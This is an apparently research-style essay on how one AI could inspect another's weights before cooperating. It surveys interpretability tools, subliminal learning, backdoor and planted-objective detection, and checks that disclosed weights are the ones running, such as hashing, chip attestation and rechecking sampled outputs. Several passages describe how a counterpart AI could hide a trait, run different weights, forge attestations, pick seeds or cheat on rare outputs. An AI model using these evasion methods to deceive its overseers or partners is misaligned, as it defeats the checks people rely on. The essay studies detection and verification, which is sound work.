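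The counterpart could also explain what its own parts do, giving the inspector an explanation to test, which is easier than finding one. Goworek and colleagues saw this work on a small scale with a Breakout network that Astra wrote by hand. Astra had described what the network's parts were for, and the two models that later translated the weights into code arrived at the same design.

A trained network has no documentation explaining its design, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents a way to make the network describe what fine-tuning has changed.

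1. The researchers make many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change, such as training on a certain topic.
2. They train a single adapter so that any of these versions, when fitted with it, correctly answers questions like "What topic have you been trained on?"
3. They fit the adapter to a version it has not seen before and ask the same questions. If the training examples were varied enough, the answers should be accurate here too.

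If the counterpart handed over the model it started from, an inspector could train its own adapter and not rely on the counterpart's choice of words. But the adapter learns from correctly labelled changes, and a change designed to escape notice might be unlike any of them.

The counterpart could help most thoroughly by retraining itself into a network that is easier to read. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in November 2025, show what this could look like. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to follow.

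Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of a network that could do a given task in Python code. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One such part, with only nine connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later layer copies that kind to the end. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary networks.

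The explanations were good enough to predict mistakes. One network closed a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An inspector needs to make predictions like this about how its counterpart will act in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

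Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. The German technology magazine t3n reported in *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* that Gao judged the 2025 model to be at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, though nobody had compared them directly. He hoped for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 within a few years. A counterpart that converted itself entirely into a sparse model would therefore lose most of the capability that made it worth dealing with. It could use a separate sparse model to negotiate instead, but the inspector would still have to trust the AI behind it.

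Gao and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, leaving the capable network as it is and training a sparse one to imitate it on a single important subject, such as deception. Small layers called bridges convert the activations of one network into those of the other, so a researcher can change something understandable in the sparse network and see whether the original responds as expected. In the first tests, changing the sparse network's record of the opening quotation mark made the original network much more likely to close with the other kind. A similar change made it more likely to end a line of code with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

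## Whether the inspector must be larger than the network it inspects

An inspector might be too small to understand the network it inspects, even with unlimited time and any number of copies. An old argument holds that a mind can fully understand only something simpler than itself. Applied to neural networks, this would mean that the inspector must be larger than the network.

1. Understanding a network means being able to predict what it will do in every case.
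2. Predicting it in every case takes as much information as the network holds.
3. An inspector can hold no more information than its own weights have room for, and it needs some of that room for everything else it knows.
4. The inspector must therefore be larger than the network.

If an inspector must be larger than the network it inspects, no two AIs can understand each other, since each would have to be larger than the other. At best, the larger AI could inspect the smaller one, and the smaller one would have to rely on what the larger one says about its own goals.

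The argument that an inspector must be larger than what it inspects fails, at least if understanding means knowing enough to cooperate. The program FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of FairBot are the same length, and each proves that the other will cooperate. Neither needs to know how the other would treat every possible opponent, because its own decision depends only on how the other will treat it.

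### Four tasks that count as understanding

People use "understanding" for at least four tasks, and only the hardest requires predicting everything. Astra wrote a Breakout player by hand, and two models translated it back into Python for Goworek and colleagues. The player is small enough to illustrate all four tasks.

The easiest task is checking an explanation that someone else supplies. A short script can check a translation by running it alongside the network and comparing their moves. The script doesn't need to analyze how either one works, and it can be far smaller than the network. However, this check can miss rare errors. If an explanation is wrong in one position in a thousand, a random sample of 49,189 positions, the number that Goworek and colleagues tried, would almost certainly expose the error. If it is wrong in one position in a million, the same sample would miss the error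 about 95% of the time, and a dishonest counterpart would choose a rare position for its lie.

Answering one question about a property is harder because nobody supplies the answer. An example is whether this player responds to the bricks. Both models found that nothing in the network connects to the brick inputs, so the bricks can't affect its play in any position. The inspector can establish this without simulating a game.

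Describing the main mechanisms takes more work. One sentence is enough for this network ("It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there"), but a description that short would leave out a great deal about a larger network.

Finally, an inspector might try to simulate everything the network could do, but much depends on which situations that includes. The translations of Astra's network matched it even on boards that can't occur in the game, because its decisive units always switch fully on or off. Opus 5.5 had written a Breakout network with much smaller weights, and exact rules for that one work only on boards that can occur. An inspector can safely ignore the impossible boards, but it can't narrow its task this way for an AI that acts in the world, because nobody can list the situations such an AI might meet.

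Mind Matters (2020) gives an example that supports the first premise. A network approves or rejects applicants using a hundred facts about each. An explanation that listed every fact and weight would be useless, so the system might name only the one or two facts that mattered most. But if the other facts also contributed, the short explanation is inaccurate, and a decision based only on the named facts might have gone the other way.

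This is a good objection to short explanations of everything a network does, but a weaker one to short answers to narrow questions. If every weight leading out of the postcode input is zero, the applicant's postcode never affects the decision, however complicated the rest of the network is. An inspector may have no such shortcut for answering "will it ever betray me?" Computer scientists have proved that no method can answer questions of this kind for every possible program, but that limit applies to inspectors of every size.

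### When a network has a shorter description

The second premise is false for any network whose behaviour has a description shorter than its list of weights. Suppose a network with 200,000 weights has learned to add on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. A table of its answers would have 12,769 entries, but one rule predicts them all: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

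An inspector needs a description of the network that is quick to use as well as short. For example, the weights of a small game-playing network follow from the game's code, the training program and the random starting values. These might fit in a few pages, and anyone who ran the training under the same conditions would get the same weights. But reading those pages wouldn't tell an inspector how the network plays.

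Many tasks have no short rule that is exactly right. Goworek and colleagues tried a simple program for recognising handwritten digits that compares each image with the average image of each digit. It needs 7,840 numbers (ten averages of 784 pixels each) and gets 82.0% of the images right. A trained network with about 26,500 weights gets 96.7% right. Someone who used the averages to predict the network's answers would be wrong on at least one image in seven, because the network correctly identifies at least that many of the images that the averages get wrong.

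The size argument does hold for functions that have no shorter description, because nobody can summarise them without losing something. Suppose a network has memorised random yes-or-no answers to a million questions. Listing the answers takes a million bits. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of answers, but fewer than $2^{999{,}990}$ descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one set in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. An inspector with room for half the answers could store those, guess the rest, and be right about 75% of the time. A more efficient code would do better, but for nearly all sets of answers, no code that fits in half the space gets every answer right.

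Language models contain a lot of material like this, such as names, dates and phone numbers, and an inspector looking for goals can ignore nearly all of it. It can't ignore a backdoor's trigger, which may be just as random. But a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 83 bits to record, about as much as ten letters of ordinary text, so even a very small inspector has room for it. Finding the trigger is the hard part, and more storage doesn't shorten the search.

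### Notes, code and time

The third premise is mistaken because an inspector can use more information than its weights can hold. A clerk who can't remember two 100-digit numbers can still multiply them with a pencil, enough paper and enough time. Similarly, an AI can save its working to disk, write programs to do calculations, and return to a problem as often as needed.

Being larger isn't enough either. The reader that Kabra and colleagues trained had about 1.5 million times as many weights as the networks it read, but it couldn't predict their outputs reliably until ordinary code handled the sequence of steps and stored the intermediate results. The reader itself stayed the same size. It had failed at first because it had nowhere to store those results, and a larger reader with the same problem might have failed too.

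A defender of the size argument could reply that the disk, the code and the copy of the counterpart are all part of the inspector. The third premise is then true, but it no longer implies that AIs of equal size can't understand each other, because each can use a disk large enough to hold the other's weights.

A larger counterpart does take more computation to inspect, because running a copy of it takes about as much computation as the original uses for the same amount of thinking. An inspector with a hundredth of the counterpart's computing power can replay only a hundredth as many decisions as the counterpart could make in the same time. In practice, a small AI could therefore inspect a much larger one only if a few well-chosen tests were enough.

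### A network with a trillion weights

If the counterpart has a trillion weights and stores each in 16 bits (2 bytes), the file takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Reading the weights as text takes many tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models read. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that a network of 13,586 weights, printed to three decimal places, came to about 62,900 tokens, or 4.63 per weight. Writing the weights as whole numbers of thousandths reduced this to 2.63 per weight. Neither format keeps the full 16 bits of each weight.

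At about five tokens per weight, the trillion-weight network comes to 5 trillion tokens. An inspector that can take in a million tokens at once would have to read it in 5 million batches. At $4 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5 in the same replication, reading the whole file once would cost $20 million.

A rich AI could pay that and divide the batches among many copies of itself. It still wouldn't understand the network, because a single batch of weights means little without the others. To work out even one word of the network's output, the copies would have to do up to a trillion multiplications in their written reasoning and pass the results to one another. Astra was already losing track of the arithmetic at 3,457 weights without code to help.

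When the network runs, chips do the same arithmetic directly. About 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights, with a few more for working space, and together they could produce a word in a fraction of a second. The inspector can also compute on the file without running the network. A program that reads 5 gigabytes a second gets through all 2 terabytes in under seven minutes. In that time it could find the largest weights in each layer, or compare the file with an earlier checkpoint to see where training changed it.

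*Same Fix, Different Weights* shows what this can achieve on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 5.5 had to pick the sycophantic model from each pair of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, the same kind of test that Astra had failed. Each version had about 100 million weights that fine-tuning could have changed. Written out as text, one version would have exceeded 460 million tokens. Claude had access to the weights and the model's vocabulary in a Python session. It picked correctly in all six attempts without running either model. Guessing would get all six right once in 64 times.

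Code helped Claude with some questions but not others. The same replication gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, each with about 7 million weights. One had learned from Python code, one from English, and one from Japanese in the Latin alphabet. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the part of the network that copies earlier text, but Claude also said the training text was English, which was wrong for two of the three models. It could calculate from the weights how the parts fit together, but it gave the most common answer about the training text.

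### Sizes in published experiments

Most experiments pair a large reader with a much smaller network. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that the models Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra. The ratios vary widely, and in some experiments the two are the same size.

| Reader | Network it read | Reader's size relative to the network |
|---|---|---|
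| Qwen 2.5 3B, trained by Kabra and colleagues | Tiny networks with about 2,000 weights | 1.5 million times |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, tested by Goworek and colleagues | Language models with 190 million weights | 140 times |
| GPT-4, in OpenAI's work on neurons | GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights | Unknown, as OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size |
| Activation oracles, in the work of Karvonen and colleagues | The model that each oracle was copied from | Equal |

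An inspector may need to see only a small part of a network. Given a clean model and one poisoned throughout training, Qwen picked out the poisoned one in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. As text, the two models together would come to nearly 2 billion tokens. Qwen's longest runs read about 10 million, or half a percent of that, so it must have found the evidence in a small part of the files. But it did no better than guessing on the harder tests, with 8 correct out of 21 when someone had poisoned the model after training and 14 out of 32 on the malicious adapters. It failed these tests even though it was 140 times as large as the model in the first and about 34 times as large as the model that the adapters modify.

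Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared readers of different sizes on the same network, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. They took features from inside it and trained other models to describe in words which inputs activate each one. A judge model then scored the descriptions of new features against reference descriptions, with 100 as a perfect match.

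A trained copy of the 8B model scored 76.2, while Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times as large, scored 63.9. This was partly because the two models represent things differently, so the larger one needed an extra layer to translate the smaller one's activations. When that layer had some training in advance, the score rose to 74.1. On a harder test with complete activations, the larger model scored 33.8, against 49.7 for the 8B model. The larger model was trained with a method that takes less compute, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the 8B model did just as well with the same method. Li and colleagues think that similarity between the two models' activations matters more than size.

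Another experiment used two unrelated models of about the same size. Llama 3.1 8B had to predict how changing Qwen3 8B's internal activations would affect its answers. For instance, while Qwen is completing "Paris is the capital of", a researcher swaps in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and Llama has to say whether Qwen's answer will change, and to what. After training, Llama got the whole prediction right 54.1% of the time, while Qwen, without such training, got 5.0% right when predicting itself. Llama's result is far from the full understanding that the size argument rules out, but it shows useful knowledge of a model its own size, learned from a limited set of training examples.

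An inspector can answer some questions about a large network with a much smaller tool. Llama 3.1 8B passes lists of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, so a linear probe on one list has 4,097 weights, about one for every 2 million in the model. Mazeika and colleagues used probes of this type to predict language models' choices. Kabra and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple linear classifiers detected backdoors from statistics about a network's weights. The probes use the results of the large network's own computation, and both the probes and the classifiers need labelled examples. An inspector could train a small tool to detect a known danger, but it would need another way to find out which dangers to look for.

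An inspector may also be less capable than the AI that produced the network it reads. Goworek and colleagues report only one Breakout network from GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 14, while Astra's best scored 550. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol translated one of Astra's networks into a program that chose the same move in every position tested. A well-organised design can be much easier to read than to invent, but ordinary trained networks are much less well organised.

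The closest thing to a small language model auditing a large one is AuditBench, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated models with 70 billion weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio. Haiku often failed, even though the hidden behaviours were simple enough to state in a sentence. The failures that Sheshadri and colleagues describe came from poor use of its tools and evidence.

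## Whether shared architecture and training make a rival easier to read

Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama suggest that similarity to a network may help an inspector more than size does. Two networks can be similar in four ways:

- They have the same architecture, meaning layers of the same type and size, with different weights in them.
- They learned from the same training data.
- They had the same random starting weights.
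- One is a fine-tuned copy of the other, or both are fine-tuned copies of one model.

The leading models of rival companies are usually alike only in their rough architecture and training data, since most are transformers trained on much of the same public text. Two companies that each fine-tune the same openly published model end up with much more similar models.

### Comparing weights one by one

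Even when an inspector has the same architecture as its counterpart, comparing their weights one by one is meaningless if the two networks were trained separately, because the units in a layer can be in any order.

A small network might have two inputs, two hidden units between input and output, and one output. Unit A multiplies the inputs by 2 and −1, and the output multiplies A's result by 3. Unit B multiplies the inputs by 0 and 4, and the output multiplies B's result by −1. If both inputs are 1, A gives 1, B gives 4, and the output is 3 − 4 = −1. Swapping the two units changes the number at all six positions in the list of weights, but the network still gives the same output for every input. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, and separate training runs end up with different orders by chance.

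Alignment methods pair each unit in one network with the most similar unit in the other, then reorder one network to match. A common test is to average the aligned networks, weight by weight, and check whether the result still works. Averaging the small network above with its swapped version gives an output of 5 instead of −1, while averaging after alignment gives the original network back. Han and colleagues describe both Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that aligns separately trained networks to merge them, and later research that extends this work to transformers.

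Alignment shows which units in two networks correspond, but not what they do. A reader that follows the calculation may not need alignment, since Astra's readings of small clinical networks hardly changed when Liu and Yang rearranged the units. Fine-tuning leaves units in their places, so an inspector with a fine-tuned copy can skip alignment, subtract one model's weights from the other's, and study the difference. A counterpart could disrupt this comparison by shuffling its units before disclosing its weights, but each unit would still closely resemble its original, so the inspector could easily match them.

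### Common concepts in separate models

Two models might represent the world in similar ways even if their weights don't correspond. In their 2024 platonic representation hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different families of models converge on overlapping internal representations. If they are right, an inspector could apply what it has learned about one model to another with no common ancestor.

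Wu and Che (2026) provide a partial test in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They used features learned from four models by different developers to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, allowing only a linear conversion. They then ran the fifth model on the reconstructed activations and measured how much its next-word predictions shifted, with 0 meaning no change. As the fifth model, Mistral 7B scored 0.43, about the same as the worst-fitting of the four. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1.25 as the fifth model, compared with about 0.18 when it was one of the four. So unrelated models have a lot in common, but the other models' features fit Qwen much less well than they fit Mistral.

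Tools seem to transfer most reliably within a family of models. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a probe that detects attacks that make a model leak text from its context. When researchers trained the probe on one Gemma, Qwen or Llama model and used it on another from the same family, its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97. Results between families varied with the pair. Models in a family tend to have similar designs and similar training data, so these results don't show which of the two matters.

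### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The best evidence on starting weights comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment.

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
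2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this largely failed when teacher and student were different models, and they proved a theorem that suggests why. Suppose a small amount of fine-tuning changes two of the teacher's weights by 3 and 1. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is now 3 + 2 = 5 higher. A student with the same starting weights has the same sensitivities, 1 and 2. To copy the higher output, training moves its weights in proportion to (5, 10). Multiplying this by the teacher's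 change, entry by entry, and adding gives 15 + 10 = 25. The sum is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. In general, if $\Delta$ is the teacher's change and $J$ holds the sensitivities, the sum is

$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so for small changes the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. A student with different starting weights has different sensitivities, so the guarantee no longer holds.

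Real training takes many steps, and the effect of each can be tiny. In a test reported in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student model copied only those outputs of a digit-recognising teacher that play no part in naming digits. Training moved the student towards recognising digits in 78% of steps. The average agreement between the direction of training and the direction that would improve digit recognition was under 0.01, where 1 would be perfect, but the student ended up naming 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

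The theorem shows that the same starting weights are enough for some transfer, but not that they are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are necessary, because the same odd patterns of numbers have to be linked to the same bias in teacher and student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer does not require them. They ran the experiment on many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no favourite animal. The table shows how many students favoured their teacher's favourite animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

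| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except in the last row) | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

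Every kind of pair showed more transfer than chance would explain, but transfer was much higher when both were the same model. Starting weights mattered more than data order in Pythia. In the OLMo family, pairs with the same training text showed slightly more transfer than pairs with the same starting weights, so neither is clearly more important in general. Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights actually shared them, and had to train replacements. A similar honest mistake could mislead an inspector that relies on a counterpart's account of its ancestry.

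Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instruction shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. How that shift affects the number lists depends partly on the model, so a different model learns much less from them.

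An inspector could turn this into a test by fine-tuning a spare copy of itself on the counterpart's outputs and checking what the copy now prefers. The test wouldn't require the counterpart's weights, and it would work best if the counterpart were a fine-tuned copy of the inspector's own model. But a negative result would mean little. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles passed strongly with one size of adapter and weakly with another, and that changing the standard instructions at the start of a conversation could make a learned preference disappear. They also found no transfer when training adjusted all the weights, though Tang and colleagues later did. These experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and none tested whether a plan to betray someone would transfer.

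The same-model advantage also depends on the training data. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for the next word, which carry more information than its chosen words, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher from the student's own model.

### Comparing a model with its ancestor

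An inspector that has both the counterpart and the model it was fine-tuned from can look at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models with planted traits in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five words or word pieces. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists, the translation included "cat" and "kitty". When the difference was added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about cat-loving coffee drinkers.

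An AI investigator received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator without the comparison did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method worked about as well when the ancestor was an older version that had not yet been trained to hold conversations, so an inspector may not need the most recent checkpoint.

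Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning that narrowly planted traits are unusually easy to find. When they compared models before and after broad training for conversation, they found little or no trace. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the investigator fail on planted false beliefs, although it also weakened the beliefs in some models. A counterpart that wanted to hide a trait could do the same.

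*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* introduced a kind of adapter that can also train a model to describe its own changes. One test used models that brought up a hidden topic only when a message began with a phrase containing a secret three-digit code. On 100 new models built from Qwen3 4B, answers given with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic. Asking the models without the adapter scored 1.21, and asking 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked without being given the codes, and it still worked when the trigger was a kind of invisible character that was not used in its training.

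But when the researchers trained an adapter to report the code instead, it got none of the 100 right for any of the five models. They compare the task to reading a program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program might print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is far harder. An inspector with such an adapter might learn that its counterpart is capable of betrayal without learning what would trigger it.

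The adapters were also narrow. One trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising the news stories that another set of models had learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that needs no trained interpreter. It compares a student's weight changes with directions for particular words, calculated from the original model. The method identified traits that students had picked up subliminally, but it too requires the original model's weights.

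### A panel of unrelated models

An inspector who doesn't have the counterpart's ancestor can instead compare the counterpart with other models, using a method such as Wu and Che's reference feature atlas.

1. They run a panel of four models on the same text and train a single sparse autoencoder on all their activations. The result is one list of features for the whole panel, which researchers have to interpret only once.
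2. They run the panel and the new model on the same text. The panel's activations determine which features are active, and the researchers fit a linear conversion from those features to the new model's activations.
3. They subtract the converted features from the new model's real activations. If $h$ is the real activation, $z$ the list of active features and $D$ the conversion, the remainder is $r = h - Dz$.
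4. They train a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the remainder, to pick out features that the panel doesn't account for.

Wu and Che tested it by planting three objectives, one at a time, in Mistral and in Qwen. The models learned to promote an invented dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocate worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first among the suspicious features. On Mistral, such a feature ranked 12th on average with a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone, and 9th with one trained on Mistral and one other model. Suppressing the top six features completely stopped the planted behaviour, and the behaviour did not appear in answers to the control prompts.

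This result is better than most from audits of planted aims, but the researchers gave the method a lot of help. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in conversations where the objective showed than in matched conversations where it didn't. Someone who can sort conversations this way already knows what the objective is, or at least when it appears. An inspector would have neither set for an aim the counterpart had never acted on.

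### Flaws that relatives have in common

A serious weakness of comparing related models is that a flaw both inherited looks normal. Suppose two AIs are fine-tuned copies of a model with a backdoor. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only the differences produced by fine-tuning, so most or all of the backdoor disappears. If both AIs inherited a disposition to break agreements whenever doing so benefits them, each could examine the other, find nothing unusual, and still have good reason to fear betrayal.

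A panel has the same problem on a larger scale. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all its members share will count as normal. When they examined ordinary Qwen, with nothing planted, the remainder contained features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. On a set of social questions, suppressing these features cut the share of Qwen's answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. But the other four models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che say a panel with closer relatives of Qwen might have shared the framing, in which case it would not have stood out.

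An inspector that understood its own flaws could suspect a closely related AI of sharing them, such as a tendency to break agreements under certain conditions. But a trained network isn't guaranteed to know how it would behave, and its explanations of itself may have the same blind spots, since the model giving the explanation is also the one with the flaw. Two AIs might also cooperate based on a similarity score, without reading each other's goals.

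The most useful relation therefore depends on what the inspector wants to know. To find out what recent training did to a counterpart, the inspector should compare it with its direct ancestor, though even a small change can be hard to spot, as Astra found with the model poisoned after training. Sharing starting weights helps mainly when the inspector learns from the counterpart's outputs. Similar architecture and training data make existing tools more likely to work, but the inspector would have to check this for each pair. To look for an inherited flaw, it needs models from outside the family, with origins as varied as possible. Even these models would not reveal an aim that ordinary training tends to give every model.

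## Proving that the disclosed weights are the ones running

An inspector could read a set of weights perfectly and still be wrong about its counterpart, because the counterpart can disclose one network and run another. Outside Tennenholtz's game, no shared computer rules this out, so the inspector needs evidence for three claims:

- The disclosed weights produced this output.
- The same weights will produce the next output.
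- No other system is acting for the counterpart.

Most of the relevant research is about commerce. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by running a smaller one, skipping some layers, or sending a stored answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the customer sees only text. Methods that work well against dishonest companies can be weak against a treacherous AI, because a company has to cheat often to save much money, while the AI may need to cheat only once.

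### Committing to the weights

A common cryptographic hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint called a hash. Even the smallest change to one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash. A counterpart can therefore commit to its weights by publishing their hash before negotiations begin. When it later hands over a file, the inspector hashes that file and compares the result with the published hash. If they match, the counterpart has not replaced the file with a more trustworthy-looking one since publishing the hash.

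Checking a file against a single hash requires the whole file, but a Merkle tree lets a verifier check a small part. Building the tree involves splitting the file into blocks, hashing each block, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. A trillion-weight network stored in a 2-terabyte file has 2 million one-megabyte blocks, and about 21 further hashes are enough to show that a particular block belongs to the file.

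A hash commitment to the weights file doesn't prove that those weights are the ones running. An AI can compute the hash from a file on disk while running a different network. A signed promise from the counterpart doesn't help either, since the counterpart might be lying.

### Attestation by the chip

With attestation, the chip vouches for what it is running.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, where software can't read it.
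2. The chip loads the program and the weights into protected memory and hashes them.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, so that the counterpart can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compares the hash with that of the disclosed weights.

Attestation takes little computation because nobody has to repeat the network's calculations. It also gives some assurance about the next output, because the protected memory is meant to stop anyone from altering the program while it runs and the inspector can ask for a new attestation at any time.

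The inspector now has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists what could fail: the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from clues such as how long operations take. The method also works only on certain chips, not including Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Physical security is a bigger problem between rivals, because the counterpart may keep the machine in its own building and have unlimited time to attack it. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection on leading processors and forge attestations. Manufacturers have generally replied that their protection was never meant to withstand such attacks. That limit may be acceptable to a customer renting a server from a large cloud company, but not to an AI whose counterpart owns the server and has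 a motive to break into it.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

An inspector that has the weights can check an output by producing it again.

1. The counterpart records each input and output, and immediately sends the inspector a hash of the record.
2. The inspector later picks some of the records at random.
3. The counterpart hands over those records in full, including any instructions and memories that were part of the input. The inspector checks them against the hashes.
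4. The inspector runs the disclosed weights on the same inputs and compares the results.

Rechecking 1% of the outputs costs the inspector about 1% of the computation that the counterpart used. If the inspector rechecks a share $q$ of all outputs and the counterpart has substituted $m$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^m$$

With $q$ at 1% and 300 substituted outputs, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. With a single substituted output, it is 1%.

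By the same arithmetic, an inspector that finds no failures in $n$ random checks can be 95% confident that the counterpart substituted less than $3/n$ of its outputs, however many machines the counterpart has. After 10,000 clean checks, that limit is 0.03%, but 10 million outputs could still include nearly 3,000 substitutions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a 1% chance of detection does little to deter cheating. Cooperation scores 3 and successful cheating scores 5. Suppose a cheat that is caught in time scores 1. If the chance of being caught is $c$, cheating scores $5(1-c) + c = 5 - 4c$ on average. This is 4.96 when $c$ is 1%, and it falls below 3 only when $c$ is above one half.

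An inspector is more likely to catch a switch to other weights if it rechecks every output that could do serious damage, such as a transfer of money, before the output takes effect. Both sides have to agree in advance which outputs those are, and they may leave out a harmless-looking message that turns out to do serious damage.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each 0.004 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally likely,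 a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed choice changes every word after it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced exactly the same text in only 16 of 20 cases. An inspector that insisted on an exact match would have accused an honest counterpart four times. If it excused every mismatch as noise, a counterpart secretly running different weights could escape detection.

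One solution is to control the randomness. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the inspector rerun the model with the counterpart's seed. If the counterpart ran the disclosed model, the rerun should pick almost the same words, so larger differences suggest that it ran something else. They could tell when a provider had stored the weights in only 4 bits each to save money, with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. The provider has to share the seed but does no extra computation.

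Another solution is to compare activations and allow for small differences. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a fingerprint of its activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The inspector runs the finished text through the model and checks that its own activations are close enough to the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text, because the inspector already has all the tokens and can process them together. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the provider and inspector used different types of chip.

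Matching activations show that a text is consistent with the model, but, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains, they don't show that the model's own random choice produced it. Suppose a model would answer an offer with "accept" 70% of the time and "refuse" 30%. The counterpart could let another program choose between them, and the activations would match either way. A shared seed prevents this only if the counterpart can't choose the seed. Otherwise, it can try seeds until one gives the answer it wants.

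### Testing whether two systems answer alike

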